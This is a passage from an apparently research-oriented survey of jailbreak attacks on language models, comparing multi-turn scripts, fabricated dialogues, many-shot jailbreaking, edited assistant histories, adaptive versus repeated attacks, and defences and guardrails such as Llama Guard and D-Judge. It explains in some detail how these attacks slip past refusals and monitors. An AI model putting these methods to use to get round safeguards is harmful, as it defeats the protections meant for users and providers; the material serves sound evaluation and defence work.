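Attacks transferred much better from GPT-4 Turbo to Vicuna than in the other direction. Vicuna is easy to jailbreak, so a search against it can stop at a weak prompt that a better-defended model would refuse. Angell, Brinkmann and He (*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, 2025) found that transfer depends on how strongly a prompt works on the original model and on how similarly the two models represent text internally. They also made the two models more alike by training the original on the new target's responses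 to harmless prompts. Attacks found on the retrained model transferred better, which is evidence that similarity causes transfer rather than only correlating with it.

Transfer rates also depend on which goals an attack achieves. PAIR's prompts for GPT-4 Turbo transferred to GPT-4 in 18 of 22 cases, a higher rate than TAP's 24 of 42. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that PAIR perhaps succeeded only on goals that are easy on any model. TAP also succeeded on harder goals, which may have lowered its transfer rate.

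Measured success rates vary between studies even for the same attack and similar models. *GUARD* (2025), which introduces a rival method, reports that 17.4% of PAIR's transfers from Vicuna to Llama 2 succeeded, compared with 1% and 0% in the table. Different requests and judges may explain much of this gap. Mehrotra and colleagues also used a lenient transfer test, in which they ran the GPT-4 judge ten times on each response and counted a success if at least one run returned yes.

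Reported success rates differ more for GCG, an attack that uses a model's internal gradients to find often meaningless strings of text. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites earlier transfer rates of over 85% to GPT-3.5, while Mehrotra and colleagues measured 8% (4 in 50). Mehrotra and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had updated its models against the attack. But Chao and colleagues measured 57% on a later version of GPT-3.5, so updates can't be the whole explanation.

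Testing a model only with prompts saved from attacks on another model can badly underestimate its vulnerability to a direct attack. Of the prompts that TAP found against GPT-4 Turbo, 14% worked on Claude 3 Opus, but TAP succeeded on 60% of requests when it searched against Claude 3 Opus directly.

Testing a model after adding a defence also requires re-running the attack. Chao and colleagues took prompts found against undefended models and sent them to models protected by SmoothLLM, which makes small changes to the incoming prompt. PAIR's success on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 48% to 25%, but the attacking model couldn't revise its prompts against the defence. Mehrotra and colleagues allowed such revision when they put Llama Guard in front of their targets. TAP's success on GPT-4o stayed about the same, at 96%, although it needed about three times as many prompts. PAIR's success on GPT-4 Turbo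 halved, from 44% to 22%, so re-running an attack doesn't always overcome a defence.

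## Attacks written before the conversation: scripts and fabricated dialogues

Attackers can also write the whole attack before contacting the target. A script contains only the user's messages, which the attacker can send unchanged to any model. A fabricated dialogue also includes assistant replies that the attacker wrote.

### One request, sent whole or in pieces

*Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues, 2024) uses scripts built from a template to compare multi-turn attacks with single prompts that have the same content. Each script contains a request in a simple code, with unrelated words replacing the revealing ones, and a key to decode it. In a harmless version, "kettle" might stand for "prize", and the request would ask a museum's guide bot where the kettle is. The single-turn form puts the key and the request in one prompt, while the multi-turn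 form sends each line of the key as a separate message, followed by the coded request.

None of these messages refers to anything the target says. In one published example, Claude 3 Opus responds to the first message by noting that the user hasn't provided the key. The next message is only a heading, and the model replies that nothing follows it. The script then sends the first line of the key without acknowledging either reply, and the conversation continues.

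Across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, the single prompts succeeded 21.0% of the time and the divided ones 24.1%. The researchers tested 382 cases and ran each prompt once, so the difference could be chance. The two forms often succeeded on different requests. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only when divided and 8.3% only as a single prompt, though both percentages are multiples of one twelfth and may come from as few as 12 requests. With GPT-3.5, a third of the successful requests worked only as a single prompt, and none worked only when divided.

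Some scripts failed because the target didn't understand the code. GPT-3.5 understood 25.0% of the single prompts and 16.7% of the divided ones. When Gibbs and colleagues counted only the cases that the models understood, success rates rose to 28.7% for single prompts and 36.1% for divided ones. A live attacker could have noticed the misunderstanding and explained the code again.

### Guardrails tested on the coded requests

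The published dataset has 4,136 harmful scripts without responses and 2,400 harmless requests in the same code. Half of the harmless requests contain alarming words, as a question about preventing domestic abuse would. A smaller file has the 382 tested cases, with the models' responses and the researchers' labels.

Gibbs and colleagues used the scripts to test two guardrails that run on general-purpose language models, NeMo Guardrails (a toolkit for adding guardrails to a chatbot) and a simpler "LLM Judge" of their own. Each ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and assessed messages either on their own or with the conversation history. An attack counted as blocked if the guardrail flagged any of its messages.

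| Guardrail | Divided attacks missed, messages in isolation | Divided attacks missed, with history | Single-prompt attacks missed | Harmless requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo, GPT-3.5 | 45.5% | 62.2% | 50% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Judge, GPT-3.5 | 5.2% | 17.5% | 27.2% | 6.4% | 77.1% |
| NeMo, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 51.8% | 96.1% | 95.6% |
| Judge, GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 14.1% | 2.1% | 35.7% |

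On GPT-4, both guardrails caught every divided attack, but NeMo Guardrails also flagged about 96% of the harmless requests, so its perfect recall is little evidence that it can tell the two apart. The judge flagged far fewer of the plain harmless requests, but it still flagged over a third of the harmless requests that contained alarming words.

The same judge missed 14.1% of the attacks when they arrived as a single prompt. The template may have made the divided form easier to catch, because a line of the key can leave an alarming word almost alone in a message, and the guardrail needs to flag only one message. Gibbs and colleagues suspect that both guardrails often relied on such words instead of interpreting the request. With GPT-3.5, both guardrails missed more attacks when given the conversation history, even though it contained everything needed to decode the request.

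The harmless requests in the same code are valuable for training because a guardrail trained only on coded attacks and ordinary chats can score well by flagging anything in code. Kim takes some of his unsafe training conversations from this dataset but his safe ones from HH-RLHF, a general collection of conversations with an assistant, so his guardrails may have been able to score well this way.

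### Scripts that a model writes in one go

Scripts from one template tend to resemble each other, so some researchers have a language model write each script from the goal. Feng and colleagues' own attacker, SEMA, works this way, as does ActorAttack when its live changes are turned off. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 10,389 such scripts, each two to six messages long, which together cover 2,665 distinct harmful goals.

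Responses did influence this collection. Song and colleagues ran each draft against several target models and kept the drafts that succeeded often. If a draft succeeded on some targets and failed on others, another model reworded it without seeing the responses. As with PAIR's prompts, other models' responses influenced the finished messages, but the next target's responses can't change them, so they are a script for a developer who wants to reuse the data.

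Song and colleagues report that their scripts' attack success rate (ASR) was up to 54.0% higher than the next-best dataset's on a small DeepSeek model and up to 34.6% higher on GPT-4.1 mini. The high ASR is partly a result of selection, because they had already discarded the scripts that usually failed. A guardrail trained on the collection would also get few examples of the clumsier attempts that real attackers make.

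### When the target refuses or complies early

A script can go wrong when its messages assume that the earlier ones worked. Suppose the museum visitor's card asks which rooms children like, which of those rooms have cupboards, which cupboard is the biggest and what is inside it. If the bot declines the second question, the third refers to cupboards the bot hasn't mentioned, but the visitor asks it anyway. An early refusal will probably weaken the rest of any script that builds on earlier responses. It should affect the coded requests less, because their pieces refer only to one another.

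A program that sends the script can resend a refused question, skip it or end the conversation, without changing any wording. Each choice produces a different transcript, so a developer who saves the responses should also save the rule the program followed for handling refusals.

The opposite problem arises if the bot reveals the clock room when asked the first question. A program that judges every response can stop there, leaving a saved conversation shorter than the script. A program that judges only the last response sends all four questions, and it may record a failure if the bot has become more guarded by the end. Such missed successes could be common, because Feng and colleagues found that one attack with seven planned messages had a much higher ASR when success at any turn counted than when only the final response counted.

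When the harmful content is in the middle of a conversation that ends harmlessly, a label based on the last response would be wrong, so the developer of a transcript guardrail needs a judgement on each turn.

### MHJ: live conversations published without the responses

A live conversation can also become a script if someone saves the user's messages and removes the responses. Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), which the data company Scale AI released in 2024, contains 2,912 user messages from 537 conversations. Kim cites it as an example of pre-scripted material and says it consists of "pre-written user turns".

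By contrast, Li, Han and colleagues created MHJ by hiring experienced red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to converse live with models that had extra defences against jailbreaks, as described in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Each red teamer had up to 30 minutes per behaviour and read the model's responses in a chat interface. If the first attempt succeeded only partly, a second person started from scratch without seeing it. Human reviewers and a GPT-4o classifier then checked the successes. For a separate set of biosecurity questions, the red teamers found 30 minutes too short, so Li and colleagues removed the limit and stopped after 240 hours in total.

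The red teamers succeeded on 51.7% to 87.9% of the 240 HarmBench behaviours, depending on the defence. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn. In the example Li and colleagues print, the second message praises the model's first response and asks the model to rework all of it, so the message makes no sense without that response.

MHJ is therefore response-dependent in origin. Some red teamers may have planned several messages ahead, but they could change any message after reading a response, and we can't tell from the dataset which ones they changed. Each conversation comes with the main tactic, the time taken, the model's temperature (a setting for how random its word choices are), and the red teamer's note on the approach and other ideas they tried. The notes might help a developer identify messages written in reaction to a response.

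The public release of MHJ keeps the system and user messages but not the models' responses. Li and colleagues removed the responses, along with many conversations about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, to keep out sensitive and export-controlled information. Kim is right that a developer must generate responses before training a transcript guardrail on MHJ, but wrong about why they are missing. The red teamers may have relied on the original responses when writing their messages, so newly generated ones may not fit. This differs from a true script, whose wording was not shaped by any earlier responses.

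The missing responses matter less for a guardrail that reads only user turns, since it can train on the messages as they are. Li and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so it is reasonable to label each conversation as a whole "unsafe". But individual messages may be safe on their own, and the same attack may fail against another model.

Other researchers already use MHJ as a set of scripts. Song and colleagues compared it with their own collection on newer models, which required replaying the saved messages to those models. On the small DeepSeek model, MHJ had the highest ASR of the four older datasets with one attempt per script. Messages from live conversations can evidently still work when nobody adapts them, though the comparison can't measure how much more often live attackers would have succeeded.

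### Red Queen, a script with prepared responses

In *Red Queen*, Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) made 56,000 attacks by inserting each of 1,400 harmful actions into 40 prepared scenarios. In each scenario, the user claims to be protecting people from someone else who is planning the action. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the scenarios, which have three, four or five turns. The researchers also joined the user's messages into a single-prompt version.

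Red Queen seems to prepare the assistant's lines in advance as well as the user's. Jiang and colleagues write that they give the target "the complete multi-turn scenario" and evaluate its response. They also describe what the assistant suggests in different scenarios, such as securing the area when the user is a police officer. In one control test, the assistant's line is always the same stock greeting. If the main attacks work the same way, they are fabricated dialogues rather than scripts, and the target writes only the final response.

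This makes one of the paper's main comparisons hard to interpret. Against GPT-4o, the three-turn attacks succeeded 87.6% of the time and the single-prompt version 64.7%. But the single prompt contains only the user's messages, so the three-turn version may differ in two ways, by dividing the text and by including cooperative assistant replies. Dividing the text alone doesn't seem to be enough to raise the success rate much. When a control test repeated a direct request over three turns, with the stock greeting in between, GPT-4o complied 0.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for one direct request. Against Llama 3 8B, the three-turn attacks did worse than the single prompt, succeeding 13.4% of the time rather than 36.8%.

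The ASR also depends on the judge. Jiang and colleagues measured 19.8% against Llama 3.1 8B, while Song and colleagues, who used Llama Guard as the judge, reported figures that imply 7.0% for the same model. When Jiang and colleagues checked an earlier version of Llama Guard against human labels, it missed 75% of the harmful responses, often because the target had added a warning to a harmful plan. Failed attacks can also be hard to recognize, because the target often wrote a harmless plan that fitted the story instead of refusing. A program that searches for typical refusal phrases would miss these failures.

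The 56,000 attacks are less varied as training data than their number implies. Song and colleagues found only 656 distinct goals among the 1,400 actions after removing near-duplicates, and each goal appears in the same 40 scenarios. A guardrail could learn to flag the scenarios themselves and so interrupt people who are genuinely worried about what someone else is planning. Jiang and colleagues also used Red Queen to train models to refuse.

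### Many-shot jailbreaking fills a prompt with invented exchanges

In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker invents a long series of exchanges, called "shots", in which an assistant answers questions that the target would refuse, and adds the real request at the end. The museum visitor who pasted in an invented conversation used the same method on a smaller scale.

Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, had a model without safety training write the exchanges and sent each complete dialogue as a single query. Against Claude 2.0, five exchanges had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. The exchanges didn't need to match the topic of the final request. When the request involved deception, exchanges about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture covering every harmful topic except deception worked about as well as exchanges about deception.

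Many-shot jailbreaking uses in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a user shows a model several English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next word. The attack uses the same ability to get the model to continue a pattern of compliance.

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding shots follows a power law:

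$$-\mathbb{E}[\log P(\text{harmful response} \mid n\text{ shots})] = C n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here n is the number of shots and P is the probability that the target gives a particular harmful response. The left-hand side is the average negative log-probability, which falls towards zero as the response becomes more likely. C sets how high it starts, α sets how quickly it falls as the attacker adds shots, and K is the value it approaches in very long prompts. When K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a log-log plot, with a slope of −α and an intercept that depends on C.

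Suppose C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is zero. These numbers are invented for illustration. With 16 shots, the negative log-probability is 2, which corresponds to a probability of about 14%. With 64 shots it is 1, or about 37%, and with 256 shots it is 0.5, or about 61%. To reach a chosen level L, the attacker needs

$$n = (C/L)^{1/\alpha}$$

shots. If training doubles C and leaves α alone, the attacker needs four times as many shots for the same result. The defence makes the attack longer, but it works only if the longer prompt no longer fits in the context window, the maximum amount of text that the model can process at once.

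### What fine-tuning changed

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, whether supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, raised the intercept. A harmful response became less likely without any shots, but extra shots still increased its probability at about the same rate. They then trained directly against the attack, using prompts with up to ten shots and a harmless final response, and tested with up to 30 shots. Again, the intercept rose and the exponent barely changed. Reinforcement learning on many-shot prompts gave the same result.

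Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) later found a larger effect in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples, a mixture of many-shot attacks that ended with a suitable response, normal conversations and some harmless pattern-learning tasks. Before fine-tuning, the model was highly susceptible to the longest attacks, which had 48 shots in most tests. Afterwards, successful attacks almost disappeared. On three of four test sets, the negative log-probability no longer fell as the number of shots increased, and on the fourth it fell more slowly. The model also refused fewer harmless requests.

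The training lengths may explain much of the disagreement. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 shots and tested on at most 48, so their tests mostly fell within the training range. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten shots and tested on up to three times as many. The studies also used different models, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Neither study shows that fine-tuning protects a model against attacks far longer than those in its training data.

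Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks on the fourth test set would resume at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They consider this safe because, by their account, the model's context window is 8,192 tokens. But Meta released Llama 3.1 with a window of about 128,000 tokens, so an attack of that length would fit.

### What changing the prompt achieved

A provider can also change a suspicious prompt before the target receives it. Anil and colleagues tested two such defences on 205-shot prompts that asked for help with deception. Putting examples of refusals in front of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%, while putting written warnings before and after it lowered the rate to 2%. They didn't measure whether the warnings made the model less useful for ordinary long prompts.

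Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, gives the same fall from 61% to 2% as an example of "classification and modification" of prompts. The fall comes from the warnings, although that phrase could suggest that a classifier detected and blocked the attacks. The result therefore doesn't measure how well a trained guardrail would do. Anthropic also wrote that it had already put some mitigations in place and had told other AI companies about the attack.

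Another defence is for the provider to remove speaker markers from anything a user types. These special markers show a chat model which text is the user's and which is the assistant's, so without them an attacker must make up other labels for the invented dialogue. Ackerman and Panickssery found that removing the markers stopped the attacks on three of their four test sets even without fine-tuning, and that it worked best combined with fine-tuning.

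Anil and colleagues had earlier got a less encouraging result on a test in which the shots teach the model to insult the user. When they translated the labels, swapped them or used "Question" and "Answer" instead, the attack kept its slope and even seemed to become more effective. Ackerman and Panickssery also found the slope unchanged on their insult test set when they changed the labels, but harmful responses became less likely. The effect of the labels probably depends on the model and on how it was trained to treat them.

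These experiments used Claude 2.0 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so their success rates are weak evidence about the models that companies offer now.

### Edited histories put invented lines in the assistant's place

An attacker who sends the whole conversation through an API can change or invent the assistant's earlier responses instead of hiding invented dialogue in a user message. The API then gives these responses the real assistant markers. Removing markers from the user's text doesn't prevent this, because the false responses aren't in that text.

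In the museum example, a developer with API access to the guide bot could send a history containing a reply the bot never wrote, such as "The prize is in one of the rooms upstairs, and I can give you more hints". The bot then has to respond as if it had written that reply. A single false line can make a request look like the next step in a conversation that the bot already agreed to. Crescendo's deletions are a milder form of editing because they remove refusals without adding fabricated responses.

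Li and colleagues say that API users can edit a model's earlier responses, but they ruled this out for MHJ. They also ruled out prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the target's next response and the target continues it. Anil and colleagues note that the chat products ChatGPT and Claude.ai didn't let users insert invented histories. A model's exposure to these attacks therefore depends on the interface as well as on its training.

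A provider could prevent edited histories by storing each conversation itself and accepting only new user messages. But this would also block legitimate uses by developers, such as adding invented exchanges to show a model what format they want, or moving a conversation from one model to another.

Ackerman and Panickssery trained their model against both versions of the attack. Half of the training attacks used the standard markers, and the other half put the dialogue inside a user message with made-up labels. A guardrail that checks only user turns reads the invented lines when they are part of a user message, but not when they arrive as earlier assistant responses.

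### The invented lines are part of the input

In a fabricated dialogue, the target's behaviour consists only of what it writes after the invented part. With a_i for an assistant line that the attacker wrote, the target's response is

$$r = M(q_{n+1} \mid q_1, a_1, \ldots, q_n, a_n)$$

Everything to the right of the bar is input. The lines a_1 to a_n look like responses, but they are not evidence of how the target behaves.

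Kim writes that for pre-scripted attacks "only user turns exist", so a developer must generate the assistant's responses. This is true of Gibbs and colleagues' scripts, but not of many-shot jailbreaking, which he also puts in this category and describes as entirely fabricated. A many-shot prompt already includes the assistant's lines, and the attack works because of them.

If a developer sent the invented questions to a real model and saved its responses, a well-trained model would refuse most of them. A hundred examples of compliance would become mostly refusals, followed by one more harmful request. Anil and colleagues placed refusals like these before a prompt as a defence. The new conversation would still contain harmful requests, so a guardrail might be right to flag it, but it would no longer be an example of many-shot jailbreaking.

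Unlike the invented exchanges, the final response was written by the target, and another model may respond differently. For refusal training, Ackerman and Panickssery kept the invented exchanges and replaced only the final answer with a suitable one. In their main experiment, they trained the model only on that final answer in the attack examples, so the harmful lines before it served as context and not as text to imitate. A developer who trained on every line marked "assistant" would teach the target to write the harmful lines the attacker invented.

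These choices require a record of who wrote each line, which the usual labels don't provide. In a saved history that an attacker has edited, a turn labeled "assistant" may be a real response, one the attacker altered, or one no model produced.

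## How much reading the responses adds to an attack

To measure how much reading the target's responses helps an attack, researchers would have to run the same attacker with and without the responses and change nothing else. Ren and colleagues came close when they stopped ActorAttack from revising its prompts during the conversation and found that it kept most of its success. Most other comparisons are between different attacks, which also differ in their instructions, number of attempts and judges.

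### Five attacks on equal terms

Zhang and colleagues removed two of those differences. They ran five attacks on HarmBench's 159 standard behaviours, first with each attack's original budget (up to 50 exchanges with the target) and a single judge. They then reran the attacks with at most ten exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarts, and counted a success only if three judges agreed. The table gives the ASRs before and after these changes.

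| Attack | Label | GPT-4o, original terms | GPT-4o, equal terms | GPT-5, original terms | GPT-5, equal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | online | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
| X-Teaming | online | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Chain of Attack | offline | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| ActorAttack | offline | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | offline | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |

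On the original terms, Chain of Attack was the strongest attack on both models, and Crescendo was fourth on GPT-4o and last on GPT-5. On equal terms, Crescendo came first on GPT-4o and second to X-Teaming on GPT-5.

The other attacks' ASRs fell for different reasons. On GPT-4o, the smaller budget alone cut ActorAttack's ASR from 64.8% to 30.8%, but it cut Foot-in-the-Door's only to 79.3%. It made little difference to Crescendo. Foot-in-the-Door's ASR fell so far overall mainly because its own judge is lenient. Under Chain of Attack's judge, which is also fairly lenient, Foot-in-the-Door's ASR was less than half what its own judge reported.

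The two online attacks, which generate every message during the conversation, also came first and second on two Llama 3 models. The narrowest gap was on Llama 3 8B, where X-Teaming scored 39.0% and Chain of Attack 34.6%, a difference of seven behaviours. Zhang and colleagues write only that the online attacks' higher success rates "may reflect" better use of the target's responses.

Their caution is justified, because the offline attacks also read responses when they repair their drafts. The ban on restarts also stopped ActorAttack from switching to a new actor after a failure. The test therefore compares attacks that write each message live with attacks that repair a draft, and it includes no attack that ignores the responses.

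Zhang and colleagues also replaced Crescendo's method of writing messages with those of the other attacks, keeping the rest of Crescendo the same, and its ASR fell substantially. This suggests that Crescendo's success depends partly on how it writes messages. But each replacement also changed the instructions and examples, so reading the responses is only one possible explanation for the drop.

Writing each message live is not enough by itself to make an attack effective. In another test with a controlled budget and a single judge, Crescendo scored 30.8% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, while X-Teaming scored 3.1%. That gap is wider than any between the online and offline attacks on GPT-5.

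The ranking also changes with the rules for retrying. *D-Judge* (Gong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran the same five attacks on GPT-4o but had them all use a judge's scores to decide when to retry. Crescendo again came first, with 81.8%, but Chain of Attack's 75.5% was slightly above X-Teaming's 73.0%. An attack drafted in advance and repaired well may do about as well as one that writes every turn during the conversation.

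### Training makes a larger difference

Feng and colleagues compared attackers that differ in training as well as in what they read. SEMA, from their earlier work, writes seven messages in advance and sends them regardless of the responses. SEMA-Auto writes each message after reading the last response and decides when to stop. TRACE, another team's attacker, also writes one message at a time. All three use attacking models trained against Llama 3.1 8B.

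The other attackers in the table had no such training. One of them, Jigsaw Puzzle, splits a request into fragments for the target to reassemble. The figures are ASRs on AdvBench with one attempt per request, and the averages cover five targets.

| Attacker | Trained to attack | Reads responses to write messages | Average | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActorAttack, live changes off | no | no | 10.1% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
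| Jigsaw Puzzle | no | no | 32.7% | 35.2% | 47.9% |
| Crescendo | no | yes | 31.5% | 33.8% | 28.1% |
| X-Teaming | no | yes | 50.0% | 46.5% | 43.8% |
| SEMA | yes | no | 74.5% | 79.0% | 54.8% |
| TRACE | yes | yes | 53.5% | 62.9% | 21.0% |
| SEMA-Auto | yes | yes | 82.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% |

Among the untrained attackers, X-Teaming averaged 17 points more than the best script, but Crescendo averaged slightly less than that script. SEMA's scripts, written by a trained model, beat TRACE and every untrained attacker. SEMA-Auto scored eight points higher than SEMA, but that gain isn't purely the effect of reading the responses, because the two also differed in training.

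SEMA-Auto's lead over SEMA depends on whether they had trained against the target. On Llama 3.1 8B, which both had trained against, SEMA was ahead by 1.5 points. SEMA-Auto led by 5 to 8 points on three of the other targets and by 21 on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A script that suits one model can't change when another model responds differently.

The results also depend on which requests are tested. Both attackers trained on 80% of AdvBench and were tested on all of it, so most of the test requests were in their training data. On HarmBench, which neither trained on, SEMA's average was 7.1 points lower and SEMA-Auto's was 0.4 points lower.

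### GPT-6 Astra and other well-defended models

Feng and colleagues also tested eight untrained attacks on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026. All eight had low ASRs, ranging from 0.4% to 5.2% on AdvBench and from 0.0% to 6.3% on HarmBench. X-Teaming, which reads the responses, had the highest ASR on both, so reading them may have helped a little.

Two attackers trained against Astra did much better. SEMA scored 59.8% on AdvBench with messages fixed in advance, and SEMA-Auto scored 61.0%. TRACE, which reads every response, scored only 4.2% even though it was also trained against Astra. Low success rates for the older public attacks are therefore weak evidence that a model would resist an attacker trained against it.

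On HarmBench, SEMA scored 26.4% against Astra and SEMA-Auto scored 38.4%, so SEMA-Auto's lead grew from about one point on familiar requests to 12 points on new ones. Its lead was also larger on HarmBench than on AdvBench against GPT-oss-120B, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but by a smaller margin. In each case, both attackers had trained against the model they were attacking. Reading the responses seems to help most when the attacker's training hasn't covered the model or the kind of request it faces.

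### Some of the gain comes from stopping in time

Feng and colleagues' main results count only the target's final response. This penalizes SEMA, which sends all seven messages even after a success. SEMA-Auto is designed to stop as soon as it succeeds.

Much of the gap between SEMA and SEMA-Auto depends on which responses count. When only the final response counted, SEMA's success rate on HarmBench averaged 67.4% across the five targets and SEMA-Auto's averaged 82.2%. When a success at any turn counted, the averages were 83.8% and 88.8%, so the gap shrank from about 15 points to 5. On Llama 3.1 8B, SEMA was about four points ahead of SEMA-Auto when any turn counted.

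Counting every turn favors SEMA somewhat, because the judge checks seven of its responses and an average of only 3.7 of SEMA-Auto's. But this count is closer to what matters in practice, since an attacker who already has the content doesn't lose it when the target later refuses. Stopping the attack in time requires reading the responses, but a judge can do that for a saved script too.

Attacks that stop on a judge's verdict can also seem more successful than they are. Feng and colleagues point out that LLM judges don't always give the same verdict on the same response, so an attack that stops at the first favourable verdict also counts the judge's mistakes as successes. TRACE relies on the same HarmBench classifier that scores the HarmBench results. It averaged 67.9% on HarmBench, 14 points more than on AdvBench, although it had trained on AdvBench.

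### A defence that misleads the attacker's judge

D-Judge, the defence that Gong and colleagues propose, makes it harder for the attacker to measure progress. A small model rewrites each of the target's responses before the user receives it. The rewrite sounds more harmful but keeps the original meaning, and an automatic check rejects any rewrite that changes it. The attacker's judge then scores a harmless response too highly, so the attacking program treats it as progress or even as success.

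D-Judge reduced the average ASR of the five attacks against GPT-4o from 58.3% to 8.6%. X-Teaming did best against D-Judge, but its ASR still fell from 73.0% to 17.0%. D-Judge also more than halved the success of PAIR and TAP, which use a judge's scores to improve a single prompt. The effect on general conversation was fairly small, with GPT-4's score on the MT-Bench test falling from 8.99 to 8.34.

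Gong and colleagues determine success from the target's original response when the attack ends, so an attack that stops too early counts as a failure. When they made X-Teaming continue after a top score, its attack success rate under D-Judge rose from 17.0% to 30.8%. Early stopping therefore accounts for some of D-Judge's effect, but X-Teaming's success rate was still less than half of what it was without the defence.

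Another version, trained to make responses sound less harmful, reduced X-Teaming's ASR to 34.8% and made the attack take more steps. Low scores shouldn't make an attack stop early, but they could make it miss a real success and continue.

These results are strong evidence that automated attacks need reliable scores, but weaker evidence that they need the content of the responses, because D-Judge preserves the responses' meaning. The experiment also made every attack use scores to decide whether to retry. Crescendo normally retries only after a refusal or when a content filter intervenes, so D-Judge might affect the original version less.

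The attacker's choice of judge also affects how well D-Judge works. With GPT-4o as the judge and a four-point scale, D-Judge reduced X-Teaming's ASR from 51.6% to 6.4%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it reduced ASR from 65.2% to 34.8%. A person reading the responses would probably be harder to mislead than either model.

D-Judge has no scores to distort when an attacker sends a script without using a judge during the attack. Gong and colleagues therefore say that it is unlikely to work against prompts already optimized on other models.

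### Repeating an attack instead of adapting it

An attacker with ten attempts can adapt after each failure or start afresh each time. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting misuse, compared the two approaches. An attacking model tried to get harmful cybersecurity requests past both a monitor and the target model's own refusals. After each attempt, it was told whether it had got past the monitor and whether it had got past the refusals. The researchers ran the attack 20 times on each of 100 requests, with up to ten attempts per run.

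They then calculated how often T independent first attempts would have succeeded. If M of the N runs for a request succeeded at the first attempt, the estimate is

$$P_{\text{indep}} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{M}{N}\right)^{T}$$

Suppose 4 of the 20 runs succeeded on the first attempt. The chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

The calculation has to be done separately for each request, because an overall average would be misleading. If half the requests succeeded 40% of the time and the other half never succeeded, the average would be 20%, but ten attempts at each request would succeed on only about half of them.

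Independent repeats succeeded more often than adaptive attempts for every number of attempts above one. This remained true after the researchers improved the attacker's instructions, raising first-attempt success from 20% to 26%. Adaptive attempts did better only when the attacking model also received examples of successes and failures from other runs, and the margin was negligible. If anything, the formula underestimates the success rate of independent repeats, because a request with a small chance of success may never succeed in 20 runs.

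The experiment used one attacker that kept retrying, much as PAIR does, so it doesn't show that adapting is useless in a conversation where each message builds on the last response. But the result fits Chao and colleagues' finding that PAIR succeeded most often on its first or second attempt. Kramár and colleagues note that the PAIR paper didn't compare the attack with independent repeats.

An attack that sends five messages should also be compared with five independent attempts, because a single attempt is too weak a baseline. *AutoAdv* (2025), a paper on an automated attacker, reports success rates of 86% over five turns and 35% for a single turn, and attributes the difference to adaptation. If every request had a 35% chance of success, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The real figure would be lower if some requests are harder than others, so adaptation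 may still have helped.

Repeated attempts also helped scripts in Feng and colleagues' tests. Against GPT-5.4 on HarmBench, SEMA succeeded on 40.9% of requests with one attempt and 81.1% with ten. SEMA-Auto succeeded on 53.5% with one attempt and 91.8% with ten. Ten SEMA attempts were therefore far more successful than one SEMA-Auto attempt, but SEMA-Auto did better when both had the same number of attempts.

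Planning many different approaches may also matter less than it seems. Zhang and colleagues compared X-Teaming, which uses a collection of separate plans, with repeated runs of Crescendo's single strategy, in which the conversations varied by chance. Crescendo reached a high ASR within a few runs, while X-Teaming needed more runs to reach about the same level.

Repeating an attack is risky, because a guardrail may flag some of the attempts and a provider may limit or suspend an account that keeps making them.

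### The same messages in a single prompt

Responses may also help an attack because they become part of the target's input. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the earlier responses are missing. They gave four models the messages from each of the 537 human-written conversations in MHJ, in order. They then merged each conversation's messages into a single prompt, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or computer code. They call this conversion M2S, for multi-turn to single-turn.

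| Target | Messages in order | Merged, range over the three layouts | Merged, best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2–85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2–88.6% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8–88.8% | 95.9% |

The abstract reports that merged prompts outperformed the original attacks by up to 17.5 percentage points. That figure compares one attempt at the original attack with the best of three merged layouts. Individually, the layouts did better than the original in six of 12 comparisons and worse in the other six. Merging therefore often preserved an attack's effect but didn't reliably strengthen it.

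Ha and colleagues also tested whether Llama Guard 3 would flag the attacks. It missed 66.1% of the original conversations and 56.6% to 58.5% of the merged prompts, depending on the layout. The attacker again did better than with the original conversations only by using the best of the three layouts for each attack, which raised the miss rate to 71.0%.

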